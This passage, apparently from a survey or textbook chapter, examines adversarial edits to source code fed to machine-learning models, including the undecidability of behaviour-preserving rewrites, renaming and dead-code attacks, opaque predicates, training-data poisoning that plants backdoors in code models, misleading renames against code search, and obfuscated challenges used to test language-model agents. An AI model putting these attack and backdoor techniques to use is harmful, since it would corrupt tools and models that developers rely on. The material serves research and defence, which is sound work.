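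Let $s$ be the text of `count_pos`, and consider a model that flags only $s$. Any other program $x$ is unflagged, and the only edit that changes this is one that turns $x$ into $s$. That edit is adversarial only if it preserves behaviour. So $x$ has an adversarial edit exactly when it is equivalent to $s$, which no algorithm can decide for every $x$. The model only compares two texts, so the difficulty comes entirely from the range of possible edits.

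The same example also rules out a weaker kind of certifier, one that never makes a false claim and eventually certifies every program with no adversarial edit, but may run forever on the rest. Let $x$ be `count_pos` with the inserted call `run(H, w)`. Then $x$ has no adversarial edit exactly when `H` never halts on `w`, and no algorithm can list all of those cases. Any certifier that makes no false claims will therefore fail to certify some programs that have no adversarial edit.

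The problem extends beyond this artificial model. Suppose that $x$ has an adversarial edit $x'$, and let $y$ be any other program equivalent to $x$. The model gives $x$ and $x'$ different outputs, so its output for $y$ must differ from at least one of them. Hence $y$ has an adversarial edit too. Having an adversarial edit is therefore a property of what a program computes, and by Rice's theorem it is undecidable unless every program has one or none does. If none does, the model gives every program the same output. Every program can have one if the model is fragile enough, for example if its output depends on whether the text has an even or odd number of characters, since adding a space to a comment would change the output. For all other models that always answer, no algorithm can certify every program correctly.

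Certifying a particular program can still be easy. With the model that flags only `count_pos`, a program that returns 7 on the empty list has no adversarial edit, because `count_pos` returns 0 on that input. Developers can also certify a program against a limited set of edits. If the attacker may only rename `n` and `x`, with ten thousand names to choose from, developers can run the model on all of the roughly hundred million versions and check whether the model's output ever changes.

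### One success is enough

An attacker needs only one working edit and doesn't have to decide whether any other candidate is equivalent to the original program. When Yefet and colleagues renamed `array` to `ttypes`, they didn't need a general equivalence checker to tell that the program still sorted its input. An attacker can also choose a fixed method of proof, list the programs that it proves equivalent to the original, and try the model on each. If any program on the list changes the model's output, the search will eventually reach it.

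Undecidability matters more when the search fails. For at least some starting programs, the list leaves out equivalent programs, and one of those might have changed the model's output. The attacker can give up and try a different program or model. A tester who wants to report that a model is robust has a harder problem. The highest loss found is only a lower bound on the worst case, so even a million failed attempts do not show that no adversarial edit exists.

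## How a fixed list of operations replaces the equivalence check

Attackers and testers do not have to check that an edited program behaves like its original if they use only kinds of edit that preserve behaviour wherever they apply. Compiler developers work in a similar way. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions and often rewrites the program to make it faster. These rewrites must not change what the program does, but no one can inspect every program a compiler will rewrite, so some researchers prove each kind of rewrite correct in advance.

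### Rules and side conditions

Lacey, Jones and colleagues (2002), in *Proving Correctness of Compiler Optimizations by Temporal Logic*, express compiler optimisations as rules of the form

$$I \Rightarrow I' \quad \text{if } \varphi.$$

Under a rewrite rule, the compiler replaces an instruction of the form $I$ with $I'$ wherever a condition $\varphi$, called the side condition, holds. The rule is correct if the rewritten program always has the same meaning as the original.

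An operation on source code can take the same form. Asgari and colleagues list one that writes out a shorthand, turning `a += b` into `a = a + b`. In Python, a safe version of it is:

> Replace `v += e` with `v = v + e` if the variable `v` holds an integer.

In `count_pos`, this turns `n += 1` into `n = n + 1`. The side condition holds because `n` starts at 0 and the function only ever adds 1 to it.

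The condition matters because, on lists, `+=` changes the existing list instead of making a new one. Suppose a function sets `ys = xs`, runs `ys += [0]` and returns `len(xs)`. On `[1, 5]` it returns 3, because both names refer to the same list. With `ys = ys + [0]` it returns 2, because the extra item goes into a separate list.

When `v` does hold an integer, both versions of the line read `v`, evaluate `e`, add the two and store the result in `v`. If two programs differ only in this line and reach it with the same variable values, they also leave it with the same values, unless evaluating `e` crashes or never finishes, which then happens in both. All the other lines are identical, so any two such programs always behave alike.

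Software can produce such proofs for more complicated rules. *Automatically Proving the Correctness of Compiler Optimizations*, by Lerner, Millstein and Chambers, presents a language for writing optimisations as rules with side conditions, and a method that proves the rules correct automatically. Course notes from the University of Washington describe a tool called PEC that compares a template for the code before an edit with a template for the code after it. A template has blanks that stand for arbitrary code, perhaps with a restriction such as "does not change `v`". If the two templates are equivalent under the side condition, the rule is safe in each of the infinitely many programs that fit the first template. Each rule needs only one proof, though the proofs get harder as the rules get more complex.

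After that, each use of the rule requires only a check of its side condition. This check can also be undecidable. Suppose `run(H, w)` and `v = []` come just before `v += e`. If `H` halts on `w`, then `v` holds a list when the program reaches `v += e`. Otherwise, the program never reaches that line. No algorithm can determine which is the case for every `H` and `w`.

A tool could avoid this problem with a stricter test, applying the rule only if every line that sets `v` assigns it a whole number written in the program or adds such a number to it. The tool can check this by reading the function. It would accept `n += 1` in `count_pos` and refuse to edit any function containing `v = []`, even where the edit would have been harmless. An attacker who needs only some safe edits can skip the doubtful ones.

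Attacks on code models sometimes use operations that no one has proved safe, and these attacks still need a weaker form of the equivalence check that the list was meant to replace. *Auto-SPT* had a language model invent 20 operations and write the code for them, and it judged their correctness by running unit tests on 1,000 edited programs. At each step, its search also discards candidates that fail an equivalence check.

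### Chains of operations

If $x$ is functionally equivalent to $x_1$ and $x_1$ is functionally equivalent to $x_2$, then $x$ is functionally equivalent to $x_2$, because all three behave alike on every input. An attacker can therefore apply one safe operation after another, and the last program will still be equivalent to the first, however different it looks.

The attacker must check each side condition against the program as edited so far, not the original. For example, inserting the line `total = 0` just before the return statement of `count_pos` is harmless, because nothing else in the function uses the name `total`. Renaming `n` to `total` is also harmless by itself. But if the attacker renames `n` and then inserts `total = 0`, the function always returns 0, because the renaming broke the insertion's side condition that the name be unused.

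A chain of valid rewrites also proves that the programs at its two ends are equivalent. *Self-Supervised Learning to Prove Equivalence Between Straight-Line Programs via Rewrite Rules* (2021) uses such chains for programs without loops or branches. Its system proposes a rewrite, checks that it is valid, applies it and repeats. If the first program becomes identical to the second, the two are equivalent, and anyone can confirm this by replaying the steps. If the system does not succeed within a set number of steps, it labels the pair "non-equivalent", which means only that it found no proof.

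Finding a chain of rewrites between two given programs can be hard, but applying rewrites to make a new program is easy. The same system makes its training examples by applying rewrites to generated programs, so each example comes with a proof of equivalence. Attackers also have the easier task, since they don't need to reach any particular program.

With a list of safe operations, the attacker's problem becomes

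$$\max_{T_1,\dots,T_k} L\big(T_k(\dots T_2(T_1(x))\dots)\big),$$

where each $T_i$ is an operation from the list, applied at a place where its side condition holds. The constraint $x' \equiv x$ has gone, because every program that the formula considers satisfies it. *Auto-SPT* makes the same substitution for clone detectors. The attacker now searches over sequences of edits instead of over all program texts.

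A chain of edits is safe only if every operation in it preserves the program's behaviour. If each step had an independent 1% chance of changing that behaviour, a chain of 20 steps would have about an 18% chance of including at least one such change. An error rate that seems tolerable for single edits can be serious for an attacker who combines many.

### The reachable set

The programs that an attacker can obtain in this way form the reachable set of the starting program $x$. *Disappearing Ink* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this set as part of a graph in which each point is a program, and an arrow leads from one program to another if a single edit turns the first into the second. The reachable set consists of $x$ and every program that can be reached from $x$ by following a finite number of arrows.

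For example, suppose the only operation renames `n` or `x` in `count_pos`, one at a time, to an unused name from a vocabulary of ten thousand that includes both. Most programs in the reachable set are at most two steps from the original. Swapping the two names takes three steps, because one variable must first take a temporary name, so an attacker limited to two steps could not do it.

Zhang and colleagues focus mainly on lists in which every edit can be undone by an operation on the list. Their example has operations for renaming variables, adding and deleting comments, adding and deleting dead code, and doing nothing. Such a list divides all programs into separate regions. If two reachable sets share a program, an attacker can turn any program in one set into the shared program, and then reach any program in the other set by undoing edits, so the two sets must be the same.

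This does not hold for a list that only deletes comments. Two versions of `count_pos` with different comments can both reach the version with no comments, but neither can reach the other, so their reachable sets overlap without being equal.

To make a list reversible, the delete operation only has to recognise the dead code snippets that the add operation can insert, whereas recognising dead code in general is undecidable. Renaming is reversible only if the vocabulary contains the original names.

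Zhang and colleagues consider an attacker who picks each edit at random. In a finite region, the chance of being at a particular program approaches a fixed value proportional to the number of edits available there, regardless of the starting point. They estimate that the number of steps this takes grows no faster than the cube of the code's length, assuming the places for edits are fixed in advance and do not overlap. Their implementation keeps regions finite by limiting the program's length to a fixed range. They used this model to study watermarks, which are statistical patterns hidden in AI-generated code, and found that standard tools for obscuring code reduced the detection of three watermarking schemes to near chance.

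The points in this graph are programs that pass a set of tests, which is a weaker condition than equivalence. Two programs in the same region are equivalent if all the operations are safe. Programs in different regions may or may not be equivalent.

### Why every safe list is incomplete

No list of safe operations that an algorithm can carry out can reach every program equivalent to the starting one, so an attacker who uses such a list gives up some of the equivalent programs.

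An algorithm can enumerate every program that such a list reaches. Starting from `count_pos`, it applies each operation to each program found so far, adds the results and repeats. If an operation has infinitely many variants, such as a renaming to any possible name, the algorithm tries a few more of them in each round. Every reachable program eventually appears. But no algorithm can enumerate exactly the programs equivalent to `count_pos`, as the edit with `halts_within` showed. Every reachable program is equivalent to `count_pos`, so the list must miss some equivalent programs.

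The algorithm can also enumerate all pairs of programs that the listed operations connect, by starting from every program at once, whereas no algorithm can enumerate all equivalent pairs.

It is even possible to write down one of the missing programs:

```python
def count_pos(xs):
    if found_within(len(xs)):
        return -1
    n = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > 0:
            n += 1
    return n
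```

Here `found_within(k)` runs the enumeration for `k` steps and returns whether the text of the function that calls it has appeared. That function can reconstruct its own text by the same trick as `mirror`. If the enumeration produced the function after, say, 5,000 steps, the function would return -1 on every input list of 5,000 items or more. It would then not be equivalent to `count_pos`, so at least one of the listed operations would be unsafe. If all the operations are safe, the enumeration never produces the function, and the function never returns -1. It is then equivalent to `count_pos`, but the operations cannot reach it.

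If someone added a special operation that leads to this function, the longer list would have a new enumeration, and the same construction would produce another missing program. Any such list therefore misses infinitely many programs.

The result depends on an algorithm being able to carry out the operations. "Replace the program with any equivalent one" is a safe operation that reaches every equivalent program, but no algorithm can list its results. Adding a language model that suggests rewrites and a prover that accepts only correct ones would make more of these programs reachable, but not all of them. Zhang and colleagues argue similarly that an attacker who has a language model rewrite the code and then tests the result explores a larger region of the search space, but still not all of it.

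The argument relies on Rice's theorem and the undecidability of checking behaviour, but undecidability alone would not rule out a complete list of operations. *Characteristics of Minimal Effective Programming Systems* (Moelius, 2012) discusses artificial programming systems that can express every computable function. In some of these, equivalence is undecidable but enumerable. An attacker there could have a complete list with a single operation, which replaces a program with any other that the enumeration pairs with it. Some systems have exactly one program for each function, so no program in them has an adversarial edit. Python differs from these systems because a programmer can write the edit with `halts_within` in it.

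No fixed list of operations is complete even for programs that always finish quickly, such as the clocked programs that Ianovski and colleagues studied, because their equivalent pairs are not enumerable either. Much simpler languages do have complete lists. For instance, the standard laws of Boolean algebra can turn any formula built from "and", "or" and "not" into any equivalent one.

The missing function above is contrived, and an attacker would have little reason to want it. More ordinary gaps matter in practice. For example, renaming variables and adding dead code will never turn `count_pos` into the one-line version `return sum(x > 0 for x in xs)`, although both return the same result for any list of numbers. Adding an operation can close any particular gap like this, so experiments are needed to measure how much a short list limits an attacker.

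### Constraints on realistic attacks

Even an equivalent program can be useless to an attacker if it looks suspicious or a routine clean-up undoes the edit. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) set out four constraints on attacks that change real objects such as programs, documents and images. They recommend that researchers state all four when designing an attack.

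The available transformations are the edits that the attacker can make automatically. The attacker searches only the reachable set, which contains the programs that these edits can produce. The edits may not be reversible. For example, an attacker who can add code but not remove it cannot undo an addition.

Preserved semantics means that the edited program must still do what the attacker needs. Because equivalence is undecidable, Pierazzi and colleagues count two programs as equivalent if they give the same result on every test in a given set. This rules out any reachable program that fails a test. If every operation is safe, tests of the program's output rule out nothing, and Pierazzi and colleagues note that an attack may preserve behaviour by construction. The tests can also check for more than functional equivalence, such as whether the program executes the same sequence of instructions.

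Plausibility concerns what a person would think of the edited code. Asgari and colleagues give the example of renaming `test_counter` to `Bq41wD71`, which is safe but would look odd to a reviewer. Plausibility is hard to check automatically, and researchers have often asked experts to judge it. Some of the most effective edits may be implausible, since a name that misleads a model can be one that no programmer would choose.

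Robustness to preprocessing means that the edit must survive any automatic cleaning before the model sees the program. If $A$ is a cleaning tool and $x'$ the edited program, the requirement is

$$A(x') = x'.$$

A tool that deletes unused variables rules out every edit that adds one, and a tool that standardises spacing rules out changes of layout. An attacker only needs the model to give the wrong answer after the tool has cleaned the program. The equation is stricter than that, because it also rejects programs in which the tool changes only something that was already in the original.

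The last constraint also suggests a defence. If a tool could convert every program in a region to the same standard version before the model processed it, no sequence of operations from the list could change the model's answer. This is easy for renaming, since the tool can number the variables in order of appearance. However, the model then loses the information in the names, which code-search models such as CodeBERT rely on heavily.

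Meeting the constraints can also change the model's input in ways the attacker did not plan. For instance, adding a call to a library function may require valid arguments and an import statement. Pierazzi and colleagues call the resulting changes side-effect features. They can help or hurt the attack, and the attacker usually cannot calculate which in advance.

### What researchers use

The lists in published research vary in length but have a common core. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen, 2025) collects 94 operations from 28 publications that used them to train, test or attack models. The most common are renaming variables, which appears in 25 publications, adding dead code, in 12, and adding an unused variable, in 10. Nine publications convert `for` loops to `while` loops and vice versa.

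| Family | What the operations change | Examples, with number of publications |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Names and other small details | Rename a variable (25), a parameter (8) or a function (8) |
| Dead or bogus code | Code with no effect on the result | Add dead code (12), an unused variable (10) or a print statement (5) |
| Control flow | Loops, branches and the order of statements | Convert `for` to `while` (9), `while` to `for` (9) or `switch` to `if`-`else` (6) |
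| Data and declarations | How the program writes and stores values | Add a neutral element (5), rewrite whole numbers as expressions or the reverse (2) |
| Function | Parameters and the division into functions | Add a parameter (5), create a function (3) |
| API | Calls to libraries, mainly for input and output | Change the input call (3) or the output call (3) |
| Formatting | Spacing only | Add whitespace (2) |

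Adding a print statement changes what a program prints, so whether the edit is safe depends on what counts as output. Some other operations in the survey need similar care. Hort and colleagues inspected 39 published operations and found that 23 changed the behaviour of some programs.

About two fifths of the 94 operations appear in only one publication. The total depends on how finely one counts. Hort and colleagues treat variable renaming as a single operation, whether the new name is a synonym, a random string or one chosen to mislead the model. Asgari and colleagues, who count different ways of renaming separately, found 121 operations in 45 papers. *Auto-SPT* counts only eight distinct operations across the earlier work it compares itself with.

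Renaming and adding dead code are common in both surveys. Asgari and colleagues found some form of renaming in 86.5% of studies, dead code in 64.5% and changes to control flow in 58%. In the survey by Hort and colleagues, 25 of 28 publications (89%) rename identifiers, and 18 (64%) add dead code, an unused variable or both.

A long list may offer few choices for a given program, because many side conditions rarely hold. Hort and colleagues took the 16 operations that had passed their inspection and tried them on 2,732 C functions. Only four, which change whitespace, comments or dead code, applied to every function, and some applied to only three functions. On average, 6.3 of the 16 applied to a given function. The range was also wide in *Auto-SPT*, where each operation could edit between 11 and 840 of 1,000 programs without causing a test to fail.

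## Renaming and dead code

Yefet and colleagues limited their edits to renaming variables and adding dead code because they considered both safe "without any semantic analysis", that is, without working out what the program does. This is close to true of their own edits. Other researchers have renamed more than local variables and inserted more than unused declarations, and some of these edits can change what a program does.

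### Conditions for safe renaming

A scope is the part of a program in which a name refers to a particular variable. In `count_pos`, the scope of `n` is the body of the function, and another function can have an unrelated variable also called `n`. A consistent renaming replaces the name everywhere it refers to the chosen variable and nowhere else. Renaming `n` in `count_pos` changes three places. A plain find-and-replace would also change the `n` in `return` and `in`, so renaming tools usually work from the syntax tree.

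The new name must be legal, which rules out reserved words such as `for`. It must also not clash with another variable in the same scope. Renaming `n` to `x` is consistent, but `x` is already the loop variable:

```python
def count_pos(xs):
    x = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > 0:
            x += 1
    return x
```

Each pass through the loop now overwrites the count with the next item. On `[1, 5]` the function returns 6 instead of 2.

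Renaming a variable can break a function even if no other variable in it has the new name. Suppose `share_pos` is the same as `count_pos` except that it ends with `return n / len(xs)`, which gives the share of positive numbers in the list. If someone renames `n` to `len`, the last line becomes `return len / len(xs)`, and the function crashes because `len` now refers to a number instead of Python's built-in function. Programmers call it capture when a renamed variable takes over a name that the code was using for something outside the function.

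Code elsewhere can also depend on a name. A Python caller can write `count_pos(xs=[1, 5])`, which fails if someone has renamed the parameter `xs` to `items`. Renaming the function itself breaks every call to it. These renamings are safe only if the editor also updates every caller, and some callers may be in other files or in other people's programs.

A program can look up a variable by name while it runs. In Python, `locals()["n"]` returns the value of the local variable called `n`, and fails if there isn't one. A program may compute the text in the brackets, or reach this line only if some other program halts, so no algorithm can always tell whether a given variable will be looked up by name. A tool can avoid this problem by not renaming anything in a function that mentions `locals`, `eval` or similar features.

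In their Java experiments, Yefet and colleagues renamed only local variables, which avoided the problems of outside callers and lookup by name. Code outside a Java method cannot refer to the method's local variables, and ordinary Java code cannot look one up by name at run time. The researchers also checked that the new name did not match that of an existing variable. This check has to include the class's fields (variables that belong to an object), because a method can refer to a field by its name alone, and if a local variable had the same name, the reference would point to that variable instead. With that precaution, a tool only needs to read names and scopes, so the claim that renaming needs no semantic analysis holds.

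Renaming a variable can change a model's prediction about a different part of the program. In one of Yefet and colleagues' C# examples, a model had to fill a gap in a method called `Equals` and correctly chose the field `DestinationType`. After they renamed a local variable in another method from `destination` to `scsqbhj`, the model chose `SourceType`. The resulting code would compile but contain a bug.

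Ramakrishnan and colleagues also rename parameters and fields. Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021) write in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs Using Optimized Obfuscations* that replacing such names "does not affect the semantics of the program in any way". This is true if the editor changes every use. But the models in both studies receive one function at a time, and other functions may use the same field. If the field keeps its old name elsewhere, the edited function refers to a field that does not exist. An attacker who has to submit working code would need to fix this. It matters less for a test of the model, because renaming the field throughout the program would give the model the same input.

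### Renaming to mislead code search

*Vulnerable Code Search* (August 2026) measured how much renaming alone can harm code search. Code search models usually convert the query and each piece of code into lists of numbers, then rank the code by how similar its numbers are to the query's. The attack takes code unrelated to a query and renames its functions and variables to raise the similarity. In one example, the Python method `write_fits` saves a table to a file. After the attack renamed it `load_fast` and replaced its variable names, its similarity to the query "fastest way to load data" rose from 0.26 to 0.68 in the model CodeT5+.

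The attack replaces every occurrence of a name with the same new name and never uses one replacement for two different names, which prevents clashes like the one between `n` and `x`. A parser then checks that the edited code is still valid. Parsing cannot detect capture, since `return len / len(xs)` is valid Python and its syntax tree has the same shape as before. The attack also renames functions, so an attacker would have to update any code that calls them. This is easy for attackers who publish their own repositories, one of the cases the study considers.

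The main test used 500 queries and 500 pieces of Python code. For each query, the researchers edited 10% of the irrelevant pieces to resemble it, using CodeT5+ to choose the names. They then tested CodeT5+ and three other models. The mean reciprocal rank fell by between 0.72 and 0.78 for all four models. For Voyage-code-3, a closed commercial model, it fell from 0.87 to 0.10.

This test favours the attacker because each query had its own version of the collection, with about 50 pieces of code edited to match that query. If all 50 rank above the right function, the query scores 1/51, or about 0.02, however well the model ranks the rest of the collection. With only five edited pieces per query, Voyage-code-3's score fell by 0.44.

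In a more realistic test, the researchers used 20 queries and a shared collection of 500 pieces of code, to which they added one edited piece for each query. The score of CodeT5+ fell from 0.79 to 0.41, while the scores of two models not used to choose the names fell by only 0.12 and 0.14. When the right function no longer ranked first, it nearly always stayed in the top five. These figures are rough because each query accounts for 5% of the score.

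General-purpose language models, which read the candidate functions directly, were also vulnerable. The researchers gave each model a description and a set of functions, including two that they had edited to resemble the description, and asked it to pick the match. On Python code, the edits lowered accuracy from 96% to 81% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 95% to 79% for Gemini-3.1-Pro. The edits worked well only when the new names looked natural. When the researchers dropped a rule that preserved each name's style, such as its capital letters and underscores, GPT-5.4-mini still scored 93%.

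Training on edited examples offered little protection. One retrained version of CodeT5+ resisted the attack, but its ordinary search score fell from 0.72 to 0.34. Another version, trained on ordinary examples as well, kept its score and resisted the old edits, but new edits aimed at it raised similarity by 0.35 on average, compared with 0.40 for the original model.

### Kinds of dead code

Some dead code never runs, such as any line after `return n` in `count_pos`. Other dead code runs but makes no difference, as `total = 0` would if placed before the loop, because nothing reads `total`.

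An editor can also hide dead code behind a condition that is always false but doesn't look it. Such a condition is an opaque predicate: the person who wrote it knows its value, but an analysis tool may be unable to work it out. Here is an example:

```python
def count_pos(xs):
    n = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > 0:
            n += 1
        if n * (n + 1) % 2 == 1:
            n = 0
    return n
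```

The second condition tests whether $n(n+1)$ is odd. One of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, so their product is even and the line that resets `n` never runs. A tool that cannot prove this must treat the function as one that might reset its count.

Whether a condition is always false can depend on the programming language. The condition `n * n < 0` is false for every whole number in Python. But an ordinary Java integer has only 32 bits, so the square of 46,341 overflows and becomes negative. In a Java version of `count_pos`, code guarded by this condition would run once the count reached 46,341.

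Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, automatically generate conditions that are always false. Each condition compares the result of a mathematical function with a number that makes the comparison false, as in `random() < 0`, where `random()` returns a number between 0 and 1. The code inside the conditional would print a message or raise an exception, but it never runs.

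### Why inserting is easier than detecting

People who insert dead code know before they add it, for example, that $n(n+1)$ is always even or that no other line uses the new variable, so they don't need to analyse the code afterwards.

Whether a line of code is dead is undecidable in general. If `count_pos` starts with the call `run(H, w)`, it reaches the next line, `n = 0`, exactly when `H` halts on `w`. An algorithm that could always tell whether a line ever runs would therefore solve the halting problem.

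No algorithm can correctly identify every line that never runs, because it could then identify every case in which `H` never halts. A tool that deletes only code it has proved dead must therefore miss some dead code.

Much dead code is still easy to find. A tool can recognise an unused variable, or a block that starts with `if False:`, just by reading the function. Attackers benefit from undecidability only if they choose dead code that is hard to recognise.

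### Insertions that change behaviour

In Python, a line can change what a function does without ever running. Suppose that someone adds two lines to `share_pos`:

```python
def share_pos(xs):
    if False:
        len = 0
    n = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > 0:
            n += 1
    return n / len(xs)
```

Python decides which names are local to a function before running it. The assignment to `len` therefore makes that name local throughout `share_pos`, even though the assignment never runs. The last line then crashes because the local `len` has no value. Adding `if False: yield` to `count_pos` turns the whole function into a generator, even though the `yield` never runs, so a call returns an object that produces values one at a time instead of returning a count. Adding code that never runs thus preserves a program's behavior only under certain conditions, such as that the added code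 uses only new names.

Compilers also restrict dead code. Java rejects a statement directly after a `return` and a loop that starts with `while (false)`, but it accepts a block that starts with `if (false)`. Ramakrishnan and colleagues declare an unused variable inside such a block, which they add at the beginning or end of the code. Yefet and colleagues put their unused declaration at the end of the method. If a method ends with a `return`, a tool has to put the new code before it, or the method will not compile. This should not weaken the attack much, since Yefet and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that other positions worked about as well. Unlike Java, Go rejects a function with an unused local variable.

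A parser will not catch all of these errors. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models*, reported that all the edited programs they sampled were compilable, but they checked this with a parser, which accepts misplaced statements and undeclared names. They also allowed edits that changed what a program does, because they wanted to plant misleading examples in a model's training data, and nobody needs to run those examples.

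Code whose result is never used can still have an effect when it runs. The line `first = xs[0]` crashes `count_pos` on an empty list, even if nothing reads `first`. The condition in front of unreachable code also runs. `random() < 0` is always false, but the call uses up a random number, so adding it changes the random numbers the program gets later, even if the programmer has fixed the seed. A condition such as `sin(x) < -2` crashes if `x` is a string.

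Some researchers enclose existing code in an exception handler, which can change the program's behavior. For example, `count_pos` raises an error if the list contains text. If a new handler catches this error and carries on, the error never reaches the caller. The edit is safe only if the handler passes on every error it catches.

Print statements are the most common of these doubtful insertions in published lists. Ramakrishnan and colleagues include them among their operations. In one of their examples, code2seq correctly predicts the name `indexOfTarget` for a Java method, but predicts `search` after they add logging statements. Srikant and colleagues also regard a print statement with arbitrary text as leaving the program's meaning unchanged.

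Adding a print statement preserves equivalence only under a looser definition, in which two functions are equivalent if they return the same values and leave the program's data in the same state. If printed text counts as output, the edited program's output changes whenever it reaches the new line. The difference may be harmless in a web server that writes messages to a log file nobody reads, but scripts often pass their printed output to another program, which an extra line can break. Tests that check only returned values will not reveal the problem.

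An attacker who wants the words of a print statement in the model's input can put the statement behind a condition that is always false, as Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi do. The statement never runs, so the edit is safe under both definitions as long as evaluating the condition has no side effects.

### Removing dead code before the model reads it

An obvious defence is to delete dead code before giving a program to the model. Compilers already remove much of it, and a similar tool could clean up source code. In *NATGVD*, Rath, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue that human reviewers and analysis tools can easily spot inserted dead code. Because they assume that defenders will do so, their attack on vulnerability detectors rewrites code that runs.

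Yefet and colleagues reply that detecting unreachable code is undecidable in general. This is true, but their edit adds a declaration that is reachable and unused, such as `int upperhexdigits`. A tool can find it by checking whether any other line mentions the variable. Many code editors already highlight unused variables.

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi have a better reply, which is that real tools miss even fairly simple conditions. They report that the compiler Clang, at its highest optimisation level, does not detect that `sin(x) < -2` is always false. JBMC, a tool that uses a constraint solver to prove facts about Java programs, also fails on this example. The developers of either tool could add a rule that a sine is never below −1, but an attacker could then switch to a different condition, since no tool can prove that every piece of dead code is dead.

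A human reviewer may notice an opaque predicate that defeats a compiler. Someone who remembers that a sine is never below −1 would immediately be suspicious of `sin(x) < -2`. Such a predicate may therefore be useless against a project that reviews its code carefully, though it could still work in large collections of code that nobody reads.

Another option is to run the program's tests and record which lines never run. This would expose code behind an opaque predicate, whatever the condition, but it would also flag legitimate code that handles rare errors. Deleting all of these lines would prevent a vulnerability detector from finding flaws in the error handling.

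Defenders also don't have to prove that code is dead. A tool can remove anything suspicious from a model's input, because this doesn't change the program that people run. Removing something important may make the model less accurate, but it won't break any software. Bielik and Vechev, for example, train a model to pick out the parts of a program relevant to its task and ignore the rest. Yefet and colleagues tested a defence that finds the variable name least similar to the other names in the code and hides it from the model if it is too unusual. This defence can work against both renaming and unused variables without analysing what the program does.

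Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi developed another such defence, against attacks on a model's training data. The attacker adds examples that contain dead code and have a label the attacker chose, so that the model learns to give this label whenever such code appears. Poisoning 1% of the data was enough for the attack to succeed on more than 93% of test programs. Using different dead code in each example worked almost as well as repeating the same code, so searching the data for one exact snippet would not be a reliable defence.

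Their defence instead looks for examples whose internal representations in the trained model stand out from the rest. For one model trained on Java code, it found at least 99.9% of the poisoned examples when these made up 5% of the data and shared a single target label. When the attacker poisoned 1% of the data and varied the dead code, the defence found 3.9%.

### Testing language-model agents with inserted code

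Testers use dead code to find out whether a model can follow a program's logic when it is surrounded by irrelevant code. Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) did this with security puzzles in *Capture the Flags*. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the solver receives a program with a deliberate weakness and must exploit that weakness to recover a secret piece of text, the flag. Their tool, Evolve-CTF, turns a Python challenge into 23 altered versions with the same weakness. A model that understands the original should be able to solve the others in the same way.

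Evolve-CTF can rename a program's variables, functions and classes, and can insert loops, conditionals, comments and redundant functions. The outermost inserted loops have conditions that are always false or ranges that are always empty, but the expressions can be complicated enough to hide this. The inserted conditionals work similarly, and in some places the tool encloses existing code in an exception handler instead.

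Inside the unreachable loops, the tool sometimes reuses names from the original program to make the code more confusing. Honarvar and colleagues consider this safe because the code never runs. But in Python, as the `len` example shows, a function will crash when it reads a global name that an unreachable loop inside it assigns to, so the tool would have to avoid such names. Honarvar and colleagues also ran each challenge's reference solution on the altered versions, which would reveal a crash in any code that the solution uses.

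They tested nine language models, four of them in two settings, on 16 challenges. The models worked as agents that could run commands and write their own scripts. Each model had five attempts at every version of every challenge in each of its settings, for a total of 1,040 attempts per type of change.

| Change to the challenge | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| Rename variables, functions and classes | 97.3% |
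| Insert comments | 97.0% |
| Insert conditionals | 95.1% |
| Insert functions | 94.3% |
| Insert loops | 88.5% |
| Insert all four | 64.0% |
| Rename, then insert all four | 55.7% |
| Apply PyObfuscator | 28.4% |

PyObfuscator is a separate tool that renames everything, encrypts the text in the program and compresses the result. The original success rate is high because Honarvar and colleagues chose challenges that models could already solve. The models solved nearly every version of three of the 16 challenges because running the program was enough to get the flag.

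Renaming made almost no difference with Evolve-CTF, although it did a lot of damage in code search. One likely reason is that Evolve-CTF picks new names at random or from a list of programming words, whereas the code-search attack used names chosen to mislead a model about a particular query. The agents could also run the code, and a program does the same thing whatever its variables are called.

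Combining types of insertion lowered the success rate far more than using one type at a time. If each type had acted independently, all four together would have lowered it to about 82%, but it fell to 64%. Code length does not explain the gap, because the tool limited the number of insertions of each type so that the combined version was about as long as a version with only one.

The models rarely gave wrong answers, even on the harder versions. In 97.9% of all failed attempts, the model reached the limit of 200,000 tokens (the short chunks of text that language models read and write), and it submitted three incorrect flags in only 1.1%. With all four insertions, the agents made about twice as many tool calls as on the original challenges, many of them searches for particular words in the code. The inserted code seems mostly to have slowed the agents down, and more attempts might have succeeded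 with a larger token limit. The models all date from 2025, so newer ones may also do better.

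## Substituting expressions and rewriting control flow

Some edits rewrite code that runs, for example by turning `x > 0` into `0 < x` or a `for` loop into a `while` loop, whereas renaming variables and adding dead code leave a program's working statements alone. Rewriting working code is attractive to attackers because a clean-up tool can't simply delete the result. But these edits are harder to get right, because whether they preserve the program's behavior depends on the types of the values, the order in which the program evaluates expressions, and which statements use each other's results.

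### Expressions

Published lists include several simple operations on expressions. Four of them can edit `count_pos`, although the last needs `n = n + 1` in place of `n += 1`. (A literal is a number or piece of text written directly in the program.)

| Operation | Use in `count_pos` | Side condition |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a comparison around | `x > 0` becomes `0 < x` | Evaluating one side does not affect the other |
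| Replace a literal with an equal expression | `n = 0` becomes `n = 7 - 7` | The new expression has the same value and type, and the surrounding code treats it as a unit |
| Add a neutral element | `return n` becomes `return n + 0` | The value is a whole number |
| Swap the operands of an addition | `n + 1` becomes `1 + n` | Both operands are numbers, and evaluating one does not affect the other |

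Turning a comparison around can change its result if its operands have side effects. Suppose `it` steps through the list `[5, 3]`, so that each call of `next(it)` fetches another item. Python evaluates the left side first, so `next(it) > next(it)` tests whether 5 is greater than 3. After the edit, `next(it) < next(it)` tests whether 5 is less than 3. Turning around part of a chained comparison can also change its result. In Python, `0 < x < 10` means that `x` lies between 0 and 10. Turning the first half around gives `x > 0 < 10`, which is true even if `x` is 50, because Python evaluates it as `x > 0 and 0 < 10`.

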